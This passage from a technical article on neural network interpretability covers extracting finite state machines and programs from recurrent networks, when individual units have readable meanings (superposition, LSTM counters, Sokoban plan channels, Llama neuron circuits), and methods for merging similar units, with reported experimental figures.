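| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 → 33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 2,621 → 14 | 2,605 → 119 |
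| Breakout | 773 | 415 | 1,888 → 8 | 1,871 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,235 | 1,625 → 12 | 1,620 → 29 |

The Pong machine has one state for each move, and the next state depends only on the current observation, so the network plays Pong without using its memory. The Bowling machine treats every image as the same observation, so it plays a fixed sequence of moves, which isn't obvious from watching it play. The Freeway network always moves up.

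In Breakout and Space Invaders, the autoencoders reconstructed rare situations poorly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The quantised network never pressed it and ran out of time. This situation hardly affects the average reconstruction error, but it accounts for much of the lost score.

Koul and colleagues also tested their method on the Tomita grammars, where finer quantisation produced a smaller final machine. For the fifth grammar, which requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, an 8-unit bottleneck gave 192 states. Minimising reduced these only to 115, and the machine was 96% accurate. A 16-unit bottleneck gave 316 states, which minimising reduced to the correct four. States that differ only because of quantisation errors still count as different, so minimising can't merge them.

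A small machine does not fully explain the network it came from. Koul and colleagues could tell whether a network used its memory, but not yet what it remembered. They had not worked out what the ten observations in Pong stood for or what the states meant in the more complicated games.

### MIPS: from a network to a program

In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues went further and turned the table into a short Python program. Their method, MIPS, has four automatic stages. They tested it on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into a new list, such as adding two binary numbers or giving the sum of the last five numbers at each step.

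The first stage looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Candidates vary in the size of the hidden state and in the width and depth of two parts, one that updates the hidden state and one that produces the output. These five numbers give about 75 million possible designs, which MIPS ranks from simplest to most complex. It trains five networks of a given design and moves to larger designs until one network is perfectly accurate on a test batch, then searches back down for a simpler design that also works. For 16 tasks, a single hidden unit was enough, and no task needed more than 81. The size can be informative. For the task of recalling the number from k steps ago, the search found a network with k + 1 hidden units, enough to hold the current number and the k before it.

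Even the smallest networks had weights that looked random. For example, a network that has to output the previous number in a list might store the current number plus the previous one in one hidden unit, and the current number minus the previous one in another. Half the difference between the two units is the previous number. Many other mixtures would work equally well, and the random starting weights determine which one training finds.

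The second stage replaces the mixture with a simpler one. If the hidden state updates linearly, so that

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b

and the output depends on U hₜ, then any invertible matrix A gives an equivalent network with hidden state A hₜ. The new weights are AWA⁻¹, AV, Ab and UA⁻¹. The output doesn't change, because (UA⁻¹)(A hₜ) = U hₜ. MIPS applies five transformations, most of them of this kind:

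- Whitening gives the hidden values a similar spread in every direction, which makes the next calculation more stable.
- Conversion to Jordan normal form, a standard simplified form for matrices, makes the hidden values as independent of one another as possible from one step to the next.
- A Toeplitz transformation, named after a type of matrix, simplifies how each input enters the hidden state.
- De-biasing removes constants that have no effect on later steps and adjusts the output to compensate.
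- Quantisation rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

Without these transformations, the program for summing the last five numbers starts one variable at 198 and another at 483, and updates them with formulas such as −b + c + 190. With the transformations, the program gives the same answers by storing the last five numbers in five variables and adding them up.

Mixing the units made them harder to read in the rotation experiment on AlexNet, but here a carefully chosen mixture makes the algorithm readable. It also discards any meaning the original units had. In the example above, the program would have a variable for the previous number but none for the sum and the difference that the original units represented. Someone who wanted to know what a particular unit did would have to go back to the original network. This is probably a minor loss for these small networks,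 since their units were mostly arbitrary mixtures to begin with. It would matter more in a network whose units each detect something recognisable.

The third stage turns hidden states into whole numbers or bits. Michaud and colleagues call the whole-number version an integer autoencoder. They give the example of a hidden unit that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between the first value and the others are 1.5, 4.5 and 6.0. The largest number that divides all the gaps exactly is 1.5, and subtracting 1.5 from 1.7 leaves 0.2. The values are therefore

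1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 and 1.5 × 5 + 0.2

so the unit is storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. The number 3, which would appear as 4.7, just didn't come up. This is a uniform quantiser that gets its step from the data, so it rounds away small errors around each value without merging values that the network keeps separate. In practice the gaps are never exact multiples, so MIPS tries many tolerances and keeps the result with the shortest description. With several hidden units, it applies the same idea to a grid of points in several dimensions.

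Some networks store bits instead. In the network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four tight clusters, enough to encode two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program.

The last stage searches for simple formulas that reproduce the resulting tables. For binary addition, it found the method taught in school, in which one bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a program-checking tool, to prove that the program correctly adds two binary numbers of any length.

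MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model but now long surpassed, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The 32 tasks MIPS solved are less varied than the total implies, because 13 of them involve only repeating or adding up recent inputs. MIPS could add in binary but not in bases 3 to 7.

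Michaud and colleagues kept only the tasks that a network had learned to perform perfectly, so all 30 failures were failures to explain a network that worked. In some, the hidden states were nearly a finite state machine, but noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fitted. A person looking at the table could still work out the rule. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, so there was no finite state machine to find, as Kolen had warned.

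### Extraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often start with too many states and merge them. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used this approach in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* to recover faithful machines for all the Tomita grammars. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simple version to study how networks learn to track whether they have seen an odd or even number of 1s. Each input sequence begins with its own state, and two states merge when the network's activation vectors for them coincide.

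Other papers extend extraction to new kinds of problem. A table can't have a column for each symbol if there are infinitely many symbols, so Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract lattice automata, which can handle very large or infinite alphabets. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts small controllers from networks that make decisions with incomplete information, so that existing tools can verify the controllers. The controllers match the network's choices as closely as possible on sampled runs, but this doesn't show how well they match on other runs.

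Ginn and colleagues used real language data instead of invented grammars, including a task that turns a dictionary form such as "run" into "runs". Their machines output text as well as read it. During training, the team penalised updates that can push hidden states further apart, which discourages the kind of divergence Kolen described. They then clustered the states with k-means and, where vectors in the same cluster led to conflicting transitions often enough, trained a small classifier to split the cluster.

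For Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the extracted machine got 86.5% of unseen words right, the same as a machine written by hand by linguistics students. For Swahili, it got 53% right, while the students' machine got 100%. It did worse still at predicting pronunciation from spelling, where its accuracy ranged from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. The network reads from left to right, so it has to choose a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it sees the next letter.

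The students' Cebuano machine has 30 states and the extracted one has 280. They are equally accurate, but the extracted one is presumably much harder for a person to follow. Ginn and colleagues were aiming for accuracy rather than readability. Minimising had already removed every redundant state, so any two of the remaining 280 treat some input differently, though that input may not be a real word.

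## Small networks whose individual units can be read

Extraction methods group whole hidden states and ignore what each unit does. In some small networks this misses the simplest explanation, which is that a single unit stores the quantity the task depends on. Size alone doesn't determine whether individual units can be read, since some networks with a handful of units look random and parts of a language model with hundreds of thousands of units make sense one unit at a time.

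### When a unit has one meaning

A unit is likely to have one meaning if its layer has at least as many units as useful features, if an activation function acts on each unit separately, and if few other units do the same job.

Each feature a network represents can have its own unit only if there are at least as many units as represented features. In superposition there are too few, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. A network can also avoid sharing units by not representing features that aren't useful enough.

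The activation function encourages training to keep features in separate units. Suppose a layer has to pass on two positive quantities, c and d. Without an activation function, its two units could just as well hold c + d and c − d, like the mixtures in the MIPS networks. With ReLU, a negative c − d becomes zero, so the mixed units lose information. They output 0.7 and 0 whether c is 0.2 and d is 0.5 or c is 0.1 and d is 0.6. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a ReLU layer like this one has a "privileged basis", and stress that this encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it.

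Redundancy is a different problem. If a network has two identical cat units, each has one clear meaning, but deleting either may change nothing because the other still works. Someone who studies one unit at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Common features get their own units, rare ones share

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know when networks share units between features. In a real network nobody has a complete list of the features, so they trained tiny networks on invented data. Each feature is absent, with a value of zero, with probability S. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the features x into a smaller number of units h, then tries to reconstruct them:

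h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature also has an importance, Iᵢ, which sets how heavily training penalises errors in reconstructing it. When feature i appears alone at full strength, the penalty is

Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where the sum covers every other feature j. The first part is the error in recovering feature i. The second is interference, meaning false signals for other features whose directions overlap with Wᵢ. Because ReLU removes negative signals, two features can point in opposite directions along the same line without interfering, as long as they don't occur together. If they do, they partly or completely cancel. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network gains more from fitting them in than it loses to the occasional mix-up.

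In one experiment, the network had five features and two units. When every feature was always present, it represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

These first networks had no activation function on h, so there was no reason for features to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU, making h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features and five units. Each feature was three quarters as important as the one before.

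| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Units that share features | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 units share 3 features | 6 |
| About 15% | 2 | 3 units share 5 features | 7 |
| About 12% | 1 | 4 units share 6 features | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 units share 8 features | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | Each feature uses a pair of units | 10 |

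The last row reaches that scheme's limit, since five units form exactly ten pairs. The table shows the best of 1,000 trained networks at each setting, and a typical network can be messier.

If the three shared features in the 20–50% row, A, B and C, have the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), then after ReLU, A alone at full strength produces the activations (1, 1), B produces (1, 0) and C produces (0, 1). The first unit responds to A and B and the second to A and C, so neither has a single meaning, but together they identify the feature. If B and C appear together at full strength, they cancel and both units output zero, as if neither feature were there. B and C coincide on a quarter of inputs when each feature is present half the time, but on only 4% when each is present 20% of the time.

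The networks in the table only had to copy their input, so Elhage and colleagues also tried a task that needs the activation function. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 units. One way to do this is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which takes two units per feature, so 40 units can serve only 20 features separately. When the features were always present, every unit still served a single feature, and the network ignored the less important ones. When each was present 1% of the time, clean units for the most important features sat alongside heavily shared ones. At 0.1%, every unit was heavily shared.

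Many of the partly shared units responded mainly to one feature and more weakly to others. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the units responded to nothing else. The precision measure used on the monarch butterfly unit has the same weakness.

### A memory cell that counts

A network can have very few useful features if its task is simple. For example, strings usually written aⁿbⁿ have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network processing them only has to track whether the b's have started and how many are still to come.

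Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained a recurrent network with ten units to recognise these strings. It was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design that carries a set of memory cells from step to step. Each cell updates separately:

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ

Here cₜ is the cell's value at step t. The gate fₜ sets how much of the old value to keep, and iₜ sets how much of the new value c̃ₜ to add. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and c̃ₜ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and c̃ₜ is 1 for an a and −1 for a b, the cell counts how many more a's than b's the network has read. As the network reads aaabbb, the cell's value goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the string balances if the cell ends at 0.

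Training produced roughly this solution. When Weiss and colleagues plotted the ten cells, the counting was plain to see. The training strings had at most 100 a's, but the network gave correct answers up to 256. Beyond that length, it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one b too many.

This mistake also comes from the cell. Its gates don't open completely, so it might add 0.99 for each a but subtract only 0.98 for each b. After 98 a's it would hold 97.02, and it would need 99 b's to return to zero. The real cell must have drifted more slowly, since it lasted until 256.

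Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a similar design with the same number of units. It never learned the rule properly. With more than 38 a's, it also accepted strings with one b too many, although the training strings went up to 100. It was 87% accurate on 1,000 test strings, compared with 100% for the LSTM, and its units were much harder to interpret.

The GRU had as many units as the LSTM, and its gates also act on each unit separately. But unlike the LSTM, it computes each new value as a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1, so no unit can leave that range. To count to 100, a unit would have to fit 100 distinguishable levels into that range and move between them precisely.

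A network's design also affects how many units a person has to read. A recurrent network with ReLU units can count without limit too, but in the solution Weiss and colleagues describe, one unit counts the a's and another counts the b's. The balance is the difference between the two counts, so a person has to read both units to find it.

### Clustering the counter

Suppose we cluster the LSTM's states into K groups and extract a finite state machine. There are K + 1 strings made of 0 to K a's, so at least two of them must share a group. Suppose these two have i and j a's, with i < j. Adding i b's to each should make the first string acceptable but not the second, yet the machine must accept both or reject both. It therefore makes a mistake on some string with at most K a's, however the groups are chosen.

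The true limit is about half that. A finite-state machine needs 2N + 2 states to accept exactly the strings with n from 1 to N: a start state, N for the number of a's so far, N for the number of b's still to come, and one for strings that can no longer be accepted. Covering the training range of 100 takes 202 states. The counter machine that Weiss and colleagues describe covers every n with one counter and three states (reading a's, reading b's, and rejecting).

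Ordinary clustering would probably do much worse than this limit. If a cluster covers ten consecutive counts, reading another a moves nine of them to a neighbouring count in the same cluster. An extraction method that keeps only the most common transition would therefore produce a machine that stays in that cluster however many more a's it reads.

Reading the cell directly gives the rule for every n within its range. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a perfect counter could reach about 16.8 million before adding 1 stopped changing the number. The trained cell's range is much shorter because it drifts.

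Rounding the cell's value could improve the network or break it, depending on the rounding step. Rounding the drifting cell above to the nearest whole number after every symbol would turn 0.99 into 1 and 1.99 into 2, so the error would never build up. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 2 would turn 0.99 back into 0, so the cell would never leave zero and the network would lose the count.

### Driving a car and pushing boxes

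Small networks with more practical tasks can also have readable units. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that steers a car using 19 units and 253 connections. It receives 32 features extracted from the camera image. Hasani told AIhub (*New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control*, 2020) that the team could identify what every unit contributed to any driving decision.

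Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) quantify this kind of claim in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They used decision trees to relate each unit's activations to the situation, such as how far the car was from the centre of its lane. For each of the resulting behaviours, they measured how much information each unit carried about it, then took the gap between the two highest values. A wide gap means that only one unit tracks the behaviour.

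The designs compared had similar numbers of units, and each was attached to its own image-processing network. In driving, the average gap was 0.39 for Lechner's design, 0.20 for an LSTM and 0.14 for a fully connected network. In controlling a simulated running robot, Lechner's design again had the widest gap, at 0.22 against 0.15 and 0.18 for the other two. One of its units followed the phases of the robot's stride, and another peaked when the robot was about to trip or flip over.

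So the design matters even at a fixed size, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the design is responsible. The comparison also isn't independent, because Hasani and Daniela Rus worked on both papers. The LSTM's modest score doesn't contradict the counting result, because driving has no single quantity that one cell could store.

The most detailed example is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. It has 1.29 million weights, but its hidden state consists of only 96 channels. A channel is one unit repeated for every square of the board, always with the same weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 by hand:

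| What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future movement of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future movement of the player in one direction | 10 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| Movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

A high value in a "box moves right" channel on a square means that when a box reaches that square, the network will push it right. Together, the channels form a map of the plan.

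To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels' activations and observed whether the player's next move changed to match. This worked 86% of the time for the box channels and more than 98% of the time for the next-move channels, but only 53% of the time for the player channels. They attribute the low figure to the player channels having no effect while the player is pushing a box.

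They also wiped the memory of all 59 movement channels at each step, which lowered the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 randomly chosen movement channels lowered it by 41.3%. These results show where the plan is, but they don't compare readable channels with unreadable ones, because 16 of the other 37 also have clear labels.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, so the SAEs had little to separate. For features that represent moves, the SAE versions scored 5.9% lower on average than the channels.

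The readable channels fit the conditions. Movement comes in four directions, for boxes and for the player, in the near future and further ahead. That makes 16 combinations, far fewer than the 96 channels, and the gates act on every channel separately. But there is some redundancy. Each direction has three to six box channels, so someone who read only one would see only part of the plan.

### Small and unreadable, large and readable

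Even the smallest networks that Michaud and colleagues found for MIPS usually had random-looking weights. Many of these networks update the hidden state using only addition and multiplication by weights. Without an activation function on each hidden unit, training did not favour separate units over mixtures of them.

A small network can also have too many features for its individual units to be readable. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) found no consistent pattern in the units of a 4-layer transformer with 128 units in each MLP layer. The transformer's task involved 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and a digit.

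*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B, a large open language model from Meta. Each of its 32 layers contains an MLP, a block that computes 14,336 activations and combines them into a shorter output vector, so the model has about 459,000 MLP units. Researchers had generally believed that such units each responded to too many unrelated things to be useful, so they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead.

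Arora and colleagues looked for the units that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. A circuit of about 200 units preserved the preference almost perfectly, and a circuit of SAE features needed about as many features to do the same. They counted a unit separately for each word position, so the number of distinct units may be lower.

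Earlier comparisons had made units look worse, partly because they used the MLP's output vector. No activation function acts on its components separately, so there is no reason for features to line up with them. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of output components. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a better method of estimating each unit's effect.

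They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit for this question had 257 units. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one unit from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

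This is good evidence that single units can have specific effects in a large model, but weaker evidence that each has one meaning. As with the weight-sparse circuits, the same unit may do something unrelated on other text. The 23 units were also chosen because their descriptions made sense, and even so, some fit their groups only loosely. One unit in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

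### Are readable units more important?

Even if some units are easy to read, they may not be the ones doing most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this at DeepMind by deleting units from image classifiers. They scored how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

where μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network did.

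In a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to its importance (rank correlation 0.095). In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, more selective units were less important (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photos, deleting selective units did no more harm than deleting others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) summed this up in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, saying that selective "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

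But selectivity for a class is a narrow test of whether people can read a unit. A unit that detects fur has an obvious meaning, yet scores badly because cats, dogs and horses all activate it. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features like this. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a later study by Ukita found that deleting units tuned to lines at a particular angle did more damage than deleting less tuned ones.

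*Selectivity considered harmful* also describes a follow-up study whose results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues when researchers deleted one unit at a time. When they deleted more and more units together, selective units did seem to help. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if several units perform the same function, the others can compensate when one is deleted.

Deletion also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because training shaped the rest of the network around them. Researchers tested this by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks didn't need selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them perform worse.

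Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The networks that did best on new images coped better with losing units than those that did worst. If that holds more widely, networks that perform well can be harder to understand by reading single units, because no single unit explains very much in a network that copes well with losing any one of them.

### Judging a network before reading it

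The number of units in a network is a poor guide to how readable they are. The LSTM and the GRU both had ten units, but only the LSTM had a clear counter. The small transformer's 128-unit layers were harder to read than the Sokoban network's 96 channels mainly because the transformer's task had far more features.

Some of the better predictors of whether individual units can be read are available before training. The network's design shows whether an activation function or gate acts on each unit separately, and whether a unit's range can hold the quantity the task needs. Redundancy is harder to judge in advance, but researchers can test for it after training by deleting units in groups.

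The number of useful features is the hardest to find out. A person can estimate it from the rules for aⁿbⁿ or Sokoban, but a language model has no such list of rules. Elhage's experiments suggest that the number also depends on how rare and how important each feature is. A language model's text contains a vast number of rare features, such as the names of people who are hardly ever mentioned, and rare features are the most likely to share units.

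## Merging similar neurons into one representative

When several units do nearly the same job, one could replace them all. The effect on the network's output depends on how much their activations differ and how differently the next layer uses them.

### What merging two units costs

Suppose two units have activations h₁ and h₂, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by the outgoing weights c₁ and c₂. Together they contribute c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ to its total. If one unit replaces them, with their mean as its activation and c₁ + c₂ as its outgoing weight, the contribution becomes (c₁ + c₂)(h₁ + h₂)/2. Subtracting the new contribution from the old one leaves an error of

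(c₁ − c₂)(h₁ − h₂)/2

The error is zero if the two activations are equal or if the two outgoing weights are equal.

Merging two neurons with similar activations can remove their combined contribution to the next unit. For example, if the neurons have activations of 0.9 and 0.7 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the next unit receives 0.2 from them. Their representative has an activation of 0.8 and an outgoing weight of 0, so the next unit receives nothing from it.

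If both weights are 1 instead, the original pair contributes 1.6, and so does the representative (2 × 0.8). As with the merged cat and dog units, the output is exact on every input, but nobody can recover 0.9 and 0.7 from 0.8.

A real layer feeds many later units. When two neurons' activations differ, merging them is exact only if every one of those units weights the two equally.

For a cluster of n units, the same subtraction gives

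Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)(hᵢ − h̄)

where c̄ and h̄ are the cluster's average outgoing weight and average activation. This is n times the covariance between the weights and the activations, so the error is large when the units with the highest activations also have the highest (or lowest) weights. Terms can also cancel by luck. Three units with activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and weights of 1, −2 and 1 contribute zero both before and after merging. On an input that gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, they contribute 0.2 before merging and still zero afterwards.

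### Building the representative

A single unit usually can't produce the mean of two units' activations. If one ReLU unit has a pre-activation of 1 and another has −1, their activations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. For the same input, a unit with the average of their incoming weights and biases has a pre-activation of 0, so it outputs 0.

Kuniya and Ohkubo work with sigmoid units, whose S-shaped curve runs from 0 to 1, and fit a unit to the mean as closely as possible. Their most accurate method has five steps:

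1. Describe each unit by its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, put these on a common scale, and cluster the units with k-means.
2. Run 10,000 images through the network. For each image, average the activations in each cluster, counting units with larger outgoing weights more heavily.
3. Work out what total would produce each average t, using the inverse of the sigmoid, ln(t/(1 − t)). An average of 0.8 needs a total of about 1.39.
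4. Use least-squares regression to find the incoming weights and bias that come closest to these totals across all the images.
5. Add up the cluster's outgoing weights, then repeat for the next layer, with the images now passing through the merged layers.

The regression minimises the error in the totals rather than in the activations. The two errors differ because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, where a large error in the total hardly changes the activation.

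On MNIST, without retraining, merging kept accuracy high at compression levels where deleting the units with the smallest weights did not. Weights worked better than activations for choosing which units to merge, but activations worked better for building the representative. Kuniya and Ohkubo think weights were better for choosing because activations on a sample of images give only partial information about a unit. The error formula suggests another reason. Their lists of activations leave out the outgoing weights, so k-means could easily put the 0.9 and 0.7 units in one cluster even when their outgoing weights are 1 and −1.

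Replacing the images with random noise still gave useful representatives but made clustering by activations much worse. A regression can learn the shape of a unit's response from almost any varied inputs, while two units that respond alike to noise may respond quite differently to digits.

None of these tests would detect explanatory loss, because they measure only accuracy. The activations from step 2 would show how much the members of each cluster differ on real images, but the method uses only their average.

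### Merging ReLU units without data

*TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2024) merges ReLU units using only their weights. For any positive c, c · ReLU(z) equals ReLU(cz), so the size of a unit's outgoing weight can move inside the activation function. In a network with one output, each hidden unit then reduces to a vector (its incoming weights and bias, multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight) and the sign of its outgoing weight. TropNNC clusters units with positive and negative outgoing weights separately, then adds the vectors in each cluster to get the representative.

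For example, suppose two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.2), both with an outgoing weight of 1. Their representative computes ReLU(2x − 0.2). It matches their sum exactly when x is above 0.2, where both units are on, and when x is below 0, where both are off. Between 0 and 0.2, only the first unit is on, and the largest error is 0.1.

The general guarantee comes from tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics whose basic operations are adding two numbers and taking the larger of them. Each network's lists define a geometric shape. Fotopoulos and colleagues prove that, for inputs up to a given size, the outputs of two networks can't differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between their shapes.

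The problem is harder with several outputs, because each output has a different best representative. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden units compute x and 1 when x is positive, and the outputs are 3x + 5 and 4x + 2. TropNNC averages the units' incoming weights and biases and sums their outgoing weights separately for each output. The outputs become 4x + 4 and 3x + 3. If these were scores for two classes, the original network would predict the first class for x below 3 and the second for x above 3, but the merged network would always predict the first. No other representative could fix this, because with one hidden unit and no output biases, the ratio between the two outputs is fixed.

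When more units remain, TropNNC can reduce such errors by alternately adjusting the representatives' outgoing and incoming weights. Three rounds of this raised the accuracy of VGG, an image classifier, from 86.2% to 91.2%, even though the adjusted network was slightly smaller.

Some networks can shrink much further than others before losing much accuracy. In a network trained on MNIST, keeping 5% of one layer's units lowered accuracy only from 98.54% to 97.06%. Shrinking VGG from 14.7 million weights to 2.75 million lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.64% to 91.71%. But in ResNet18, trained on ImageNet, removing 2% of the weights lowered accuracy from 69.75% to 61.30%. ResNet18 has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, and Fotopoulos and colleagues suspect that their approximation works badly with these. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, compared with CIFAR-10's ten, so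 the network may have less spare capacity.

In theory, they recommend treating two units as similar only if both their incoming and outgoing weights point in similar directions, but their experiments used ordinary distance. The recommended criterion would protect distinctions that the next layer uses. It can't show whether a person would have found either unit meaningful, because the method doesn't take into account what the units respond to.

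### Merging units to make proofs cheaper

Formal verification means proving that a network behaves correctly on every input in some range, for example that no small change to an image's pixels can change its label. This is very slow for large networks. Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) merge units first in *DeepAbstract*, then try to carry the proof from the smaller network back to the original.

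One method runs a set of images through the network, records each unit's activations and uses k-means to group units with similar activations. In each cluster, it keeps the unit closest to the centre, gives it the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights and deletes the others. It searches for the smallest number of clusters in each layer that keeps accuracy above a set level.

If the representative is an existing unit instead of an average, each deleted unit causes an error equal to its outgoing weight times the gap between its activation and the representative's, so equal outgoing weights no longer make the merger exact. With outgoing weights of 1 and 1 and activations of 0.9 and 0.7, keeping the first unit gives 1.8 instead of 1.6. But the representative was part of the original network. If it detected loops in handwritten digits before the merger, it probably still does, whereas an average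 of several units may have no clear meaning. The representative's outgoing weights do change meaning, since they now include the effects of the deleted units.

Ashok and colleagues tested networks with six hidden layers on MNIST, allowing accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point.

| Units per layer | Units removed | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.10 |
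| 200 | 30.2% | 0.10 |
| 300 | 39.9% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 61.7% | 0.01 |

Wider networks contain more units that behave alike. When the researchers merged similar units until accuracy fell to about 95%, each of the last three layers shrank to around 30 units, whether it had started with 50 or 500.

Merging also made verification faster. With 1,000 units per layer, the verification tool timed out after an hour on the original network but finished the merged one in under 21 minutes. That proof covers only the merged network. To extend a proof to the original network, the researchers widen the range of each activation by the distance between the deleted units and their representative, then check whether it still holds.

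They tried this on a network with 300 units per layer, which the tool could verify directly for 197 of 200 images.

| Units removed | Images with a proof for the original network |
|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 |
| 15.3% | 190 |
| 18.1% | 63 |
| 19.4% | 0 |

In the last row, the tool still verified the merged network itself for 196 images. If accuracy were the only criterion, a network of this size could lose 39.9% of its units. A merged network can therefore be accurate and provably robust even when nothing proved about it applies to the original. Similarly, an explanation of how the merged network works may not apply to the original.

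The distances this method records come closer to measuring explanatory loss than anything else in these merging algorithms. They show how much activation detail each merger discards on the test images, and a person can use the record of cluster membership to go back and inspect the merged units. But a distance can't show whether the discarded detail was meaningful. Two units might differ by 0.2 because one responds to slant, or just because of noise.

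### Why correlated units aren't necessarily redundant

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) report that 85% of the units in BERT, an early language model from Google, are redundant, as are 92% of those in XLNet, a similar model.

They recorded the activations of all 9,984 units on a large body of text and calculated the correlation between every pair. They then clustered the units, using 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation as the distance between two units, and kept one randomly chosen unit from each cluster. They trained classifiers on the remaining units for eleven language tasks and compared their scores with those of classifiers trained on all the units.

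The 85% figure comes from a distance threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, groups of units can merge when the average correlation between them is only 0.3. The table gives the results for BERT at several thresholds, with the number of units averaged across the eleven tasks.

| Lowest average correlation for merging | Units kept | Parts of speech | Sentiment | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
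| No merging | 9,984 | 95.7% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.9 | 8,072 | 95.4% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| 0.3 | 1,488 | 96.2% | 89.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.2 | 1,050 | 96.1% | 89.2% | 82.6% |
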